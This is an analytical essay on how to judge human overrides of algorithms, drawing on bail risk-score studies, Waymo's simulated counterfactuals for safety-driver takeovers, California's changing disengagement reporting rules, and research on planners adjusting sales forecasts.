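The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are on record. Suppose that a quarter of them, about 49, had a new arrest, which is the rate for all the cases. Following the score would have avoided those 49 errors but imposed cash bail needlessly on the other 146. For another 89 people, the judge chose cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how they would have behaved on signature bonds, so the calculation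 has to allow for anything from none of them being arrested to all of them.

| Change if the score decided alone | None of the 89 would reoffend | All 89 would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds followed by a new arrest | −49 | +40 |
| Needless cash bail | +57 | +146 |
| Total errors | +8 | +186 |

Even under the assumption most favourable to the score, following it would lead to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions. It could lead to either more or fewer signature bonds followed by a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the actual outcomes, after allowing for chance and using both halves of the trial to narrow the bounds.

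The total depends on how the errors compare. Let ℓ be the harm of one needless bail order if a signature bond followed by a new arrest counts as 1. The distance between the two limits is then

(1 + ℓ) × (share of cases that the score would release but whose outcome is missing).

When ℓ is 1 and there are 89 such cases out of 943, the gap is 19 percentage points, or the 178 errors between +8 and +186. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method narrows this gap by using outcomes from whichever half of the trial had more of them observed.

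Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge reliably did better than the score if ℓ is at least 1.78. For lower values the answer is unclear, and they found no value between 0.01 and 100 at which the score reliably did better. They also gave the score's inputs to a language model, Llama 3, which was much more likely than the judge to impose needless bail, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

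### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether the algorithm would do better without the judge, but not about whether the score helps judges. Angelova and colleagues could not test the second question because every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score. Their results are compatible with the finding that the score did not help in Dane County, since judges who override good advice badly may get no benefit from receiving it.

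The cut-off most likely explains that disagreement. In the half of the Dane County trial without scores, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. About a quarter of all defendants had a new arrest. Even a score that ranked everyone perfectly by risk would therefore recommend needless bail for about 11% of defendants at that cut-off, while a perfect judge who imposed bail on 25% could avoid the error entirely. The trial shows that the PSA's recommendations were too strict by this standard, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

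Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the release rate. Let p be the share of defendants who would commit misconduct while free, R the share whom the judge or algorithm releases, and m the share of all defendants who are both released and commit misconduct. The share detained needlessly is then

(1 − R) − (p − m) = 1 − R − p + m.

If the judge and the algorithm have the same R, any difference in m produces an equal difference in needless detentions. Whichever makes fewer errors of one kind also makes fewer of the other, so the answer doesn't depend on ℓ, which is how much worse one error is than the other. In Dane County their values of R differ, so ℓ matters.

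Researchers could test this explanation with the data they already have. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works for any rule that uses recorded facts, including a PSA with its cut-off raised so that it imposes cash bail on 25% of defendants. If the judge still did better than this rule, the cut-off could not be the whole explanation.

The number of judges probably matters too. Angelova and colleagues averaged over 62 judges whose ability varied widely. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding with and without the score, and do not compare judges. A trial with one or a few judges could not show how a typical judge performs, because it might happen to include someone from the best tenth.

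The hearings also differ in what a judge can learn from them. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. At the hearing that PBS Wisconsin described, lawyers for both sides argued their case before Asmus decided. If that was typical, the Dane County judge had a better chance of hearing useful information missing from the score. Overrides may be more useful where people have better information, even if they are no more skilled.

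The tools and the decisions also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its score from local cases and updated it several times, and the score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model. A score built for national use may fit a particular county less well. Angelova and colleagues studied whether defendants were released, and counted missed court dates as well as new arrests. The main Dane County results cover only cash bail and new arrests. Some defendants there paid the bail and went home, so the judge's choice was often less drastic than jail.

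Neither study is clearly more reliable for the question they share. The Dane County trial needs fewer assumptions, because the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases, but it gives only a wide range for the score's performance and covers only part of the trial's cases. Angelova and colleagues get a much more precise answer from twenty times as many cases, but they rely on extending a line beyond most of the data. Their result is the better guide to how an average judge compares with a well-fitted score. The Dane County result is a reason to check the cut-off before adopting a score's recommendations.

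### Replacing a bad rule without the missing outcomes

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, an October 2026 draft by Liu, Molinari and Velez, shows that a court can sometimes improve its software without learning how the detained defendants would have behaved. It gives a test of whether an existing rule could be the best available. A rule fails if, however one fills in the missing outcomes, some other rule would be more accurate or fairer without being worse in any respect. Accuracy here means the error rate in each of two groups, and fairness means how similar the groups' detention rates are.

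When a rule fails, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a score recommends jail for everyone with an old shoplifting conviction, but judges have released all of these people and only 5% committed misconduct. Recommending release for them would reduce errors, regardless of the unknown behaviour of other defendants. The change must also not widen the gap between the groups' detention rates.

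A more precise answer is possible if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the people judges detained would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. This assumption is as doubtful for bail as for loans, since the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have noticed things that the software did not record. The method also compares only rules that use recorded facts, so it can find a better algorithm to compare judges with, but it cannot evaluate a judge's own overrides.

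## Self-driving test cars and simulated counterfactuals

Researchers had to study other defendants to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The missing outcome is easier to estimate for a self-driving car, because engineers can rerun its software from the moment a human took over. Companies that test such cars on public roads usually put a safety driver behind the wheel. A switch from automated to manual driving, called a disengagement, is an override if the driver initiates it, but not if the software hands over control after detecting a fault.

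For about a decade, California required companies to report their disengagements every year, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology failed or safety required the driver to take "immediate manual control". Companies had to describe the cause and state whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. They also had to report their test miles, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement.

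### What a count of takeovers leaves out

The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International reported one disengagement every 5,596 miles for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and one every 1,254 miles for Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", so the more than fourfold difference doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's software is that much better.

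A takeover adds one to the disengagement count whether the driver prevented a crash or was only nervous. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable. A replay may show that nothing was wrong, that the car was stuck but safe, or that it was about to hit someone. Companies also counted different things. Apple reported every disengagement for half of one year, including ordinary software warnings, then switched to reporting only significant ones, and its numbers looked much better.

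In an invented example, two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software, which makes five errors that would cause a collision if nobody took over.

| | Drivers take over early | Drivers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a collision | 5 | 4 |
| Needless takeovers | 95 | 16 |
| Collisions | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The company whose drivers wait looks five times better, although it had the only collision. Publishing the counts therefore gives managers a reason to discourage takeovers. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, adds that the metric rewards companies for testing in easier conditions.

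The reports also covered a shrinking share of the driving and left out the cars that companies trusted most, because companies did not have to report disengagements or mileage for cars they had moved from testing to commercial deployment. According to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving its cars to deployment.

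### Rerunning the software

Waymo published a method for finding out what individual takeovers had achieved. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel from January 2019 to September 2020. The results are for the 2019 software, so they are weak evidence about Waymo's current cars, but the method is still a useful example of how to score overrides.

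Engineers first give the software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate how it would have driven for the next few seconds. They use the version that was running in the car at the time, since a later version might avoid a collision only because developers had learned from that takeover.

They then check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else. An overlap does not prove there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted differently. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing down, and the vehicle behind seems to run into it because the driver behind had no reason to brake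 in the real event.

When paths overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a behaviour model. The model has a reaction time and a limited ability to brake or swerve, which Waymo calibrated with data on real collisions and near-collisions. If the car and the other road user still touch, the engineers count a simulated contact. They grade its severity by what the car hits or is hit by, and by the speed and angle of the impact. The grades run from S0, where they expect no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

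The simulation estimates L_i(machine), the loss that would have followed if the human had not intervened. Pharmacists who review drug alerts have to judge that loss themselves, and nobody can test how the Soviet chain of command would have responded in 1983.

### What the operators prevented

Schwall and colleagues report 47 contacts, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

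| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deploys | 1 | 8 |
| S1, an airbag deploys in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The cars had 20 actual contacts. In two of them the operator had already taken over, and the simulation showed a moderately more severe impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated contacts, with the more severe outcome. One other contact happened with nobody at the wheel, which leaves 19 actual contacts for cars with operators. If the simulations are right, these cars would have had 46 contacts without any takeovers, so the operators prevented 27, or 59%, and made two others less severe. Ordinary drivers might not do as well, because Waymo selects its operators for their driving records, trains them and monitors them for drowsiness.

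Counting some of these takeovers as rescues requires a guess about what another person would have done. Late one night, an operator took over when a car approached on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, Waymo's software stopped its car, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If that driver would have swerved in time, the takeover did not prevent a collision.

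The results do not show how often takeovers did harm. An operator might brake sharply and be hit from behind when the software would have driven on safely. The two reclassified cases show that Schwall and colleagues counted at least some contacts that followed a takeover. But the researchers describe no case in which the simulated outcome was better than the real one, and they do not say whether any of the remaining 18 contacts followed a takeover. In 14 of those, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. If a takeover caused one of these collisions, they counted it against the software instead of the operator.

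### Why 99.9% is not the share of needless rescues

Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. They counted every switch out of automated mode, a much broader definition than California's, so an operator who takes the wheel to park at the end of a shift would count. They say that "only a tiny fraction" of these disengagements had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show how often worried operators were wrong.

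If 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1% of all disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo once reported one every 11,000 miles, according to Templeton. At that rate, 6.1 million miles would produce about 555 disengagements, and 29 contacts would be about 5% of them. The true share for safety takeovers could be higher or lower, because Waymo did not publish how many there were.

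With so many disengagements, even a very accurate simulation could miss a large share of the contacts. If it wrongly showed no contact in one disengagement out of 1,000, it would miss at least 29 contacts, and the true number would be double the published one.

### How far to trust the simulations

The simulations are fairly credible because they cover only a few seconds, and a car's speed and braking distance largely determine where it can be two seconds later. The short horizon leaves out second collisions, such as when a car spins into another lane after the first impact. Schwall and colleagues consider this a small omission because in 99% of comparable police-reported collisions between vehicles, no later impact was worse than the first.

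A more serious weakness is that the engineers use the behaviour models only when paths overlap. The models can therefore rule out an apparent collision but cannot add one that the first check missed. For example, a cyclist might stop because he sees the operator brake. He still stops in the simulation, even if the software would not have braked and he would have ridden into the car's path. This probably makes the count of simulated contacts too low.

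The models are also deterministic, so they give the same reaction every time in the same situation. In an invented example, the driver of the following car has two seconds to react in each of 100 similar takeovers. If the model's driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, the simulation shows no contacts. But if one real driver in ten needs more than two seconds, there would have been about ten contacts. If the model's driver took 2.1 seconds, the simulation would show 100 contacts, which is also wrong. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real people might have behaved differently in either direction, and they suggest giving each possible outcome a probability.

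Waymo evaluated its own product with its own secret models, so outsiders can read its descriptions of the contacts but cannot rerun the simulations. The company benefits from reporting few contacts, but its engineers also use the simulations to find faults, so they have a reason to make them accurate. Waymo also voluntarily disclosed 27 simulated contacts that nobody outside the company could have discovered.

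An independent assessor could test the simulations without publishing the software. The assessor could start them at moments when nobody took over and compare the predicted contacts with the recorded ones. These should be tense moments, such as when another car cuts in sharply, because accurate predictions on an empty road would be little evidence of accuracy in the situations where operators take over.

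### Observed contacts are different evidence

Once cars drive without operators, real collisions can replace many of the simulated ones. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, discusses the company's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 contacts and no reported injuries. Only two of the contacts were comparable to those in a national database of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

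Favaro and colleagues stress that all 20 of these contacts happened, while most of those in the 2020 paper were predictions about cars with operators on board. The estimate of 46 contacts without takeovers in 2019 comes to 7.5 per million miles, compared with 20 per million in the later data. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The earlier simulations may have missed contacts, or the later driving may have been harder, since Waymo had by then expanded to California. Favaro and colleagues don't explicitly rule out combining the two sets, but doing so would be a mistake, because the pooled rate of 9.3 per million would describe neither set and would hide the difference between them.

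Comparing either set with human drivers raises another problem, which Favaro and colleagues call a "credibility paradox". Waymo's sensors detect even the slightest contact, but about 60% of human drivers' crashes that damage only property go unreported to the police. Records of serious human crashes are much better, but Waymo's cars had too few serious crashes for a reliable comparison. Waymo therefore has the most data on its cars' minor crashes, for which the human record is worst. Simulated minor contacts add to that data but help little with comparing serious crashes.

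### California drops the reports

In April 2025, California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed expanding disengagement reporting by making the reports monthly and including takeovers that a company's simulations later showed to be unnecessary. By December, the department had instead agreed to abolish the reports. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) says that the industry was "collectively opposed" to the expansion and saw no connection between disengagements and safety.

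The new rules won approval on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that many disengagements are precautionary or routine and that other measures would give a more accurate picture of safety. Companies must now report the following events every month:

| Event | When a company must report it |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably |
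| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it |
| Hard braking | During testing on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, the car slows by 3 metres per second or more, braking at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second |

Companies must also report mileage and crashes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the new reports, except those on hard braking, also cover deployed cars. This closes part of the gap in the old record. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions would start later than others. The requirements to report system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and mileage begin 120 days after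 the regulations take effect, which is 26 August 2026 if the count starts on the day of approval.

The rule the California DMV adopted requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company cannot leave out a failure just because its own model predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The department can also request sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the takeover, which could help it check a company's account.

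The new reports should contain far fewer needless takeovers, but they will probably also miss many rescues. In nearly all of the 47 contacts in Waymo's 2020 paper, another road user had broken a rule or made another error. In one simulation, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and Waymo's car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the collision. If the software was working as designed, the operator who took over was responding to the lorry, not to a system failure. But the reporting form lists "actions of other road users" as a possible cause of a failure, so companies may disagree about such cases.

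The incentive to intervene less also remains. If a driver lets a faulty system continue and nothing goes wrong, the company still has no system failure to report. Dropping the old counts was reasonable if the aim was to stop misleading comparisons between companies. But the old counts at least included precautionary takeovers for safety, which researchers studying overrides could have asked companies to simulate.

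### Help from a distance

A driverless car can still receive human help. California distinguishes remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal while it keeps control. An assistant who replaces the car's plan with a better one has overridden the car. The DMV proposed a permit for each remote assistant, but dropped the proposal after companies objected that assistants do not drive.

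Remote help that works may not appear in the new reports. A stopped car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, so the company need not report an immobilisation if a remote assistant's advice gets the car moving again. If the advice fails and a person has to drive the car away, the company must report the stop and what people tried first. The reports will therefore make remote assistants look less useful than they are.

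During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Many of these stops might not have counted as immobilisations under the new definition, however long they blocked a street, because the cars eventually completed their trips.

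Waymo's method would be hard to apply to such cases. A few seconds of simulation can show whether a moving car would have hit a lorry, but not whether a stopped car would have solved its own problem after ten minutes. For that, engineers would have to model the surrounding traffic for much longer, and the result would depend far more on guesses about what other people would have done. A company could instead delay its advice by a random interval of a few seconds when waiting is safe, and record how often the car moves off by itself.

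## Sales forecasts adjusted by hand

Waymo needed a simulation to estimate what its cars would have done without a takeover, but a company that forecasts its sales can often score an override by subtraction. Its software predicts next month's sales of each product from past sales. Planners review the figures, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing and production, and change some of them, which forecasters call judgemental adjustment. If the company stores the software's forecast, the planner's forecast and the actual sales, it can compare both forecasts with the same outcome. The record also includes forecasts that planners left alone and adjustments that made no difference, so it doesn't depend on people remembering the most striking successes.

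### Scoring one adjustment

Businesses call the score forecast value added. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, defines it as the loss from the earlier forecast minus the loss from the later one. This is the same calculation as b_i, the benefit of an override. If loss is the size of the error in units, then

value added = |software's forecast − sales| − |planner's forecast − sales|.

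In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) give an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The first row below scores that adjustment, and the other rows show what happens if sales are higher.

| Sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 620 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
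| 640 | 40 | 10 | +30 |

Sales were 620, so the planner was right that the software's forecast was too low but raised it too far. The adjustment makes the forecast more accurate only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

### Four companies

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. On average, adjustments made forecasts more accurate at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

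*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures that may differ slightly from the published ones. Its main measure is the absolute percentage error, the size of the error divided by actual sales. The means below leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Adjusted forecasts | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
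|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell but the mean error rose, so a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. The planners generally chose the right forecasts to raise, since the software's median forecast for those products was about 10% below sales. But their own median forecast was about 9% above sales, so they typically raised forecasts about twice as much as they should have.

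Small adjustments contained little information. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the smaller half went in the right direction 55% of the time and the larger half 74%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need courage to make a large change, so they make one only when they have good information. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and, as they tire, accept later ones with little scrutiny. Still, Fildes and colleagues found that preventing the smallest half of adjustments would probably not improve accuracy, but it would save time. The pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on forecast reviews.

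Fildes and Goodwin blame the excessive increases mainly on optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* offers another explanation. Companies often aim to have enough stock to meet demand nearly all the time, and planners with that target in mind may forecast unusually high demand instead of the most likely level.

Fildes and Goodwin also write that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the remaining ones would have reduced the mean error by over 20 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for all adjustments together. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a ban, because the 20 points appear to be the average gain on the 3,392 lowered forecasts alone, while the 3.6 points also cover the 4,013 raised ones. Averaged over both groups, the gain from a ban would have been about 9 points, still more than double what the planners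 achieved.

The data also contain signs of missed overrides, which can't be detected from most override logs. The software's forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left alone had a mean error of 60.5%, whereas repeating the previous month's sales would have given 37.5%. The median error on these software forecasts was 13.6%, so the planners were usually right to leave them alone but apparently missed a few very bad ones.

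### How the error measure changes the verdict

Even when analysts have both forecasts and the outcome, they can disagree about whether planners helped. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) examined a longer run of data from the maker of household products, with 4,779 adjusted forecasts. With the most extreme 2% again excluded, the adjustments raised the mean percentage error from 34.5% to 37.2%. But by the measure Davydenko and Fildes prefer, the same adjustments improved accuracy by 10%.

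The disagreement arises because percentage error is the error divided by actual sales, so the same error counts for more when sales are low. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units in each of two months, the planner raises both forecasts to 150, and the company sells 50 units in the first month and 200 in the second. The software's errors are 50 and 100 units and the planner's are 100 and 50, so in units they do equally well. In percentages, the software's errors are 100% and 50%, an average of 75%, while the planner's are 200% and 25%, an average of 112.5%.

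Davydenko and Fildes instead divide the planner's average error in units by the software's, separately for each product. They average these ratios with a geometric mean, so that halving the error on one product cancels out doubling it on another. Upward adjustments had looked harmful when measured by percentage errors, but by this measure they improved accuracy by 4%, still much less than the 29% improvement from downward adjustments.

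*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis, is less encouraging about planners. It applied a common method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward ones were particularly useful. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them override it. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead.

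### Why accuracy and profit can disagree

Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners, whose upward adjustments look very bad in the four-company study, were often deciding how much to stock rather than predicting sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 units to reduce the risk of running out, and the company would still call the result a forecast.

Raising a forecast by hand can make it less accurate and still increase profit. Suppose demand is 450, 500 and 550 units in three successive weeks, and a retailer earns $9 on each unit it sells and loses $1 on each unit left over. If it forecasts and stocks 500 units each week, its errors total 100 units and it earns $13,000. If it forecasts and stocks 550, its errors total 150 units but it earns $13,350, because running out costs nine times as much per unit as having stock left over. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise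 a retailer that made such adjustments, because it had never worked out what risk of running out was worth accepting.

An experiment can measure the effect of overrides on profit directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing poorly performing products from particular stores. The company's merchants, who chose what the stores stocked, rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. As with the randomised risk scores in Dane County, randomisation made it possible to estimate an outcome that would otherwise have gone unobserved.

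The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most products were in the mature or declining stages, where the software did better. If growth-stage products accounted for a tenth of the profit at stake, for example, overrides must have cut profit on the rest by about 9%, and allowing them only for growth-stage products would have raised total profit by about 2.3%.

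Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that the software has no sales history to learn from for new parts, while merchants can ask their suppliers. These manufacturers also sell parts to car dealers, who handle repairs during the warranty period, so they learn early which parts are failing. This is good evidence that people sometimes have useful private information. The four-company study was less likely to detect such information because Fildes and colleagues left out products without a continuous forecast history, which would exclude many new ones.

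A merchant could also forecast better than the software and still lose money, because a more accurate forecast increases profit only when it leads to a better decision. Suppose the software expects a store to sell one unit of a part each year and the merchant correctly expects two. If the shelf space costs more than the profit on two units, the store loses money by keeping the part.

The car-parts experiment tested overrides in only one direction, since merchants kept products the software would have removed. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested another one-way override at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts, and managers who follow fashion trends can lower prices further, but they have to propose the same discount in every country.

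Zalando's first experiment covered 32,000 products and blocked only overrides that a profit prediction had marked as poor. Blocking them raised profits. Because the researchers had deliberately selected bad overrides, this result doesn't show that managers should lose the power to override. In the second experiment, with about 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The overrides that the company expected to do well raised profits. Companies may therefore do better by screening overrides than by allowing or banning all of them, provided the prediction remains accurate.

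### Planners and AI forecasts

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent built on a language model do some of the planner's work by adjusting the statistical forecast, using evidence about events such as promotions. If a planner then changes the agent's forecast, the company needs to store all three forecasts to divide the credit fairly. Suppose the statistical forecast is wrong by 100 units, the agent's by 80 and the planner's by 90. A company that keeps only the first and last will credit the planner with reducing the error by 10 units, when the agent reduced it by 20 and the planner increased it by 10. *Phorecaster365* therefore keeps the forecast from every stage.

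People may still add something when the AI is good. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game in which they ordered stock for products with real demand data. A standard formula recommended orders, and in some versions a language model revised them. The scores measure profit.

| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
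| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the model's order and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who could override each of the language model's orders scored about 11% higher than the model alone, while those who could only give it occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues found that players stepped in when the model misread the situation, such as when it failed to detect a lost shipment. The models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Flash, are well behind the best now available, so the advantage of human overrides may have shrunk. A classroom game also lacks the meetings and sales targets that seem to push company forecasts upwards.

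### Demand that empty shelves hide

In the game, Baek and colleagues showed players the full demand even after stock ran out. Real companies often see only their sales, which equal demand or the available stock, whichever is lower. A planner's forecast can therefore affect the sales figure that the company later uses to judge it, because the forecast influences how much the company stocks.

Suppose customers want 120 units of a product and the software forecasts 120. A planner lowers the forecast to 80, the company stocks 80, and all of them sell.

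| | Judged by recorded sales (80) | Judged by true demand (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error | 40 | 0 |
| Planner's error | 0 | 40 |
| Value added | +40 | −40 |

The record shows a perfect correction, although the planner turned away 40 customers. Spare stock makes this less likely, and a manufacturer that logs orders it cannot fill can still see the missing demand. But where sales are the only evidence, downward adjustments can look more accurate than they are, whereas wrongly raising a forecast leaves unsold stock that reveals the mistake. Stockouts could therefore explain some of the apparent superiority of downward adjustments. Fildes and colleagues describe their outcomes as actual sales, and their results do not show how much demand went unmet.

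Dropping weeks with stockouts from the analysis would not solve the problem, because demand was highest in those weeks. A company could instead choose some products at random and stock the higher of the two forecasts, accepting that some goods would go unsold. If demand stays below that amount, sales equal demand. If demand is higher, both forecasts were too low, and the higher one is closer by exactly the difference between them. In the example, the company would stock 120 units, and even if customers wanted 200, the planner's value added would be −40. The company can therefore score every adjustment in this sample without knowing the full demand, as long as the extra stock does not attract customers.

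### Promotions and rare shocks

Promotions create a similar problem, because a company may plan them around the forecast. Planners at most of the four companies named promotions as the main reason for their adjustments. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units and a planner, expecting a promotion to do well, raises this to 160. The company buys 160 units, but only 110 customers want one at the planned price, so the sales team cuts the price further and sells 150. The planner's value added is +40, although without the extra discount it would have been −40. The high forecast helped cause the high sales, and the company may have lost money on the discount. To detect this, the company would have to record the promotion planned at the time of the forecast and every later change to it.

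A good record in ordinary months is also weak evidence of how planners handle a crisis. The four companies' data cover 2003 to 2005, so they can't show how planners coped when the 2020 pandemic changed what people bought. Even with newer data, the usual statistics would obscure much of how planners performed in a crisis. For example, if ten of 1,000 adjusted forecasts came from a crisis, leaving out the most extreme 2% could remove all ten.

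Planners might be especially useful in such a crisis, because they can hear that shops are about to close while the software still relies on last year's sales. The finding that large adjustments tend to do better also suggests this, as does the fact that some players in Baek and colleagues' game noticed lost shipments. But those large adjustments were mostly for events such as promotions, which planners had seen many times before. In an unfamiliar crisis, planners could easily overreact or assume that a brief surge in demand would last.

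Companies that stored both the automated and the adjusted forecasts through 2020 could compare how much value the adjustments added in the first months of the pandemic with how much they added the year before. The result would be less reliable for products that sold out, because recorded sales would understate demand when planners were making some of their largest adjustments.

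## What a fair account of overrides has to include

A company that stores both the software's forecast and the planner's can score an override within a month, while specialists still disagree about the alarm that Petrov rejected in 1983. The other cases fall between these two in how hard they are to judge, and their records are not all biased in the same direction.

| Case | What enters the record | How the counterfactual is estimated | Which way the bias runs | What remains unknown |
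|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Mainly one officer's own account, given years later | Guesses about each step from a confirmed alarm to a launch | Towards a dramatic rescue | Whether the Soviet command would have believed the alarm |
| Nuclear close calls | Cases that governments revealed and compilers chose | Historians' reconstructions, plus a rough limit from the absence of war | Mostly towards rescues, though secrecy hides some of those too | How much was judgement and how much was luck |
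| Experiments on near misses | Every participant's answer | Another group reads the same case with a different ending | Towards praise after good results and blame after bad ones | How large the effect is in a real inquiry |
| Airline pilots | Crashes in detail, faults that crews handled hardly at all | Similar flights, simulators and radar tracks | Against pilots | How often a fault would have caused a crash without the crew |
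| Drug alerts | Nearly all overrides, few checks of accepted alerts | Pharmacists' verdicts, injuries in patients' charts | Either way, depending on the criteria and the sample | How patients would have fared on another drug |
| Bail | Misconduct by released defendants only | Similar defendants released by lenient judges, or a randomised trial | Hides needless detention | How the jailed defendants would have behaved |
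| Test cars | Takeovers, with few details | Engineers rerun the software | Counts reward companies whose drivers rarely intervene | How often a takeover did harm |
| Sales forecasts | Both forecasts and the sales | Subtraction | Towards lowered forecasts when stock runs out | Unmet demand, and how planners do in a crisis |

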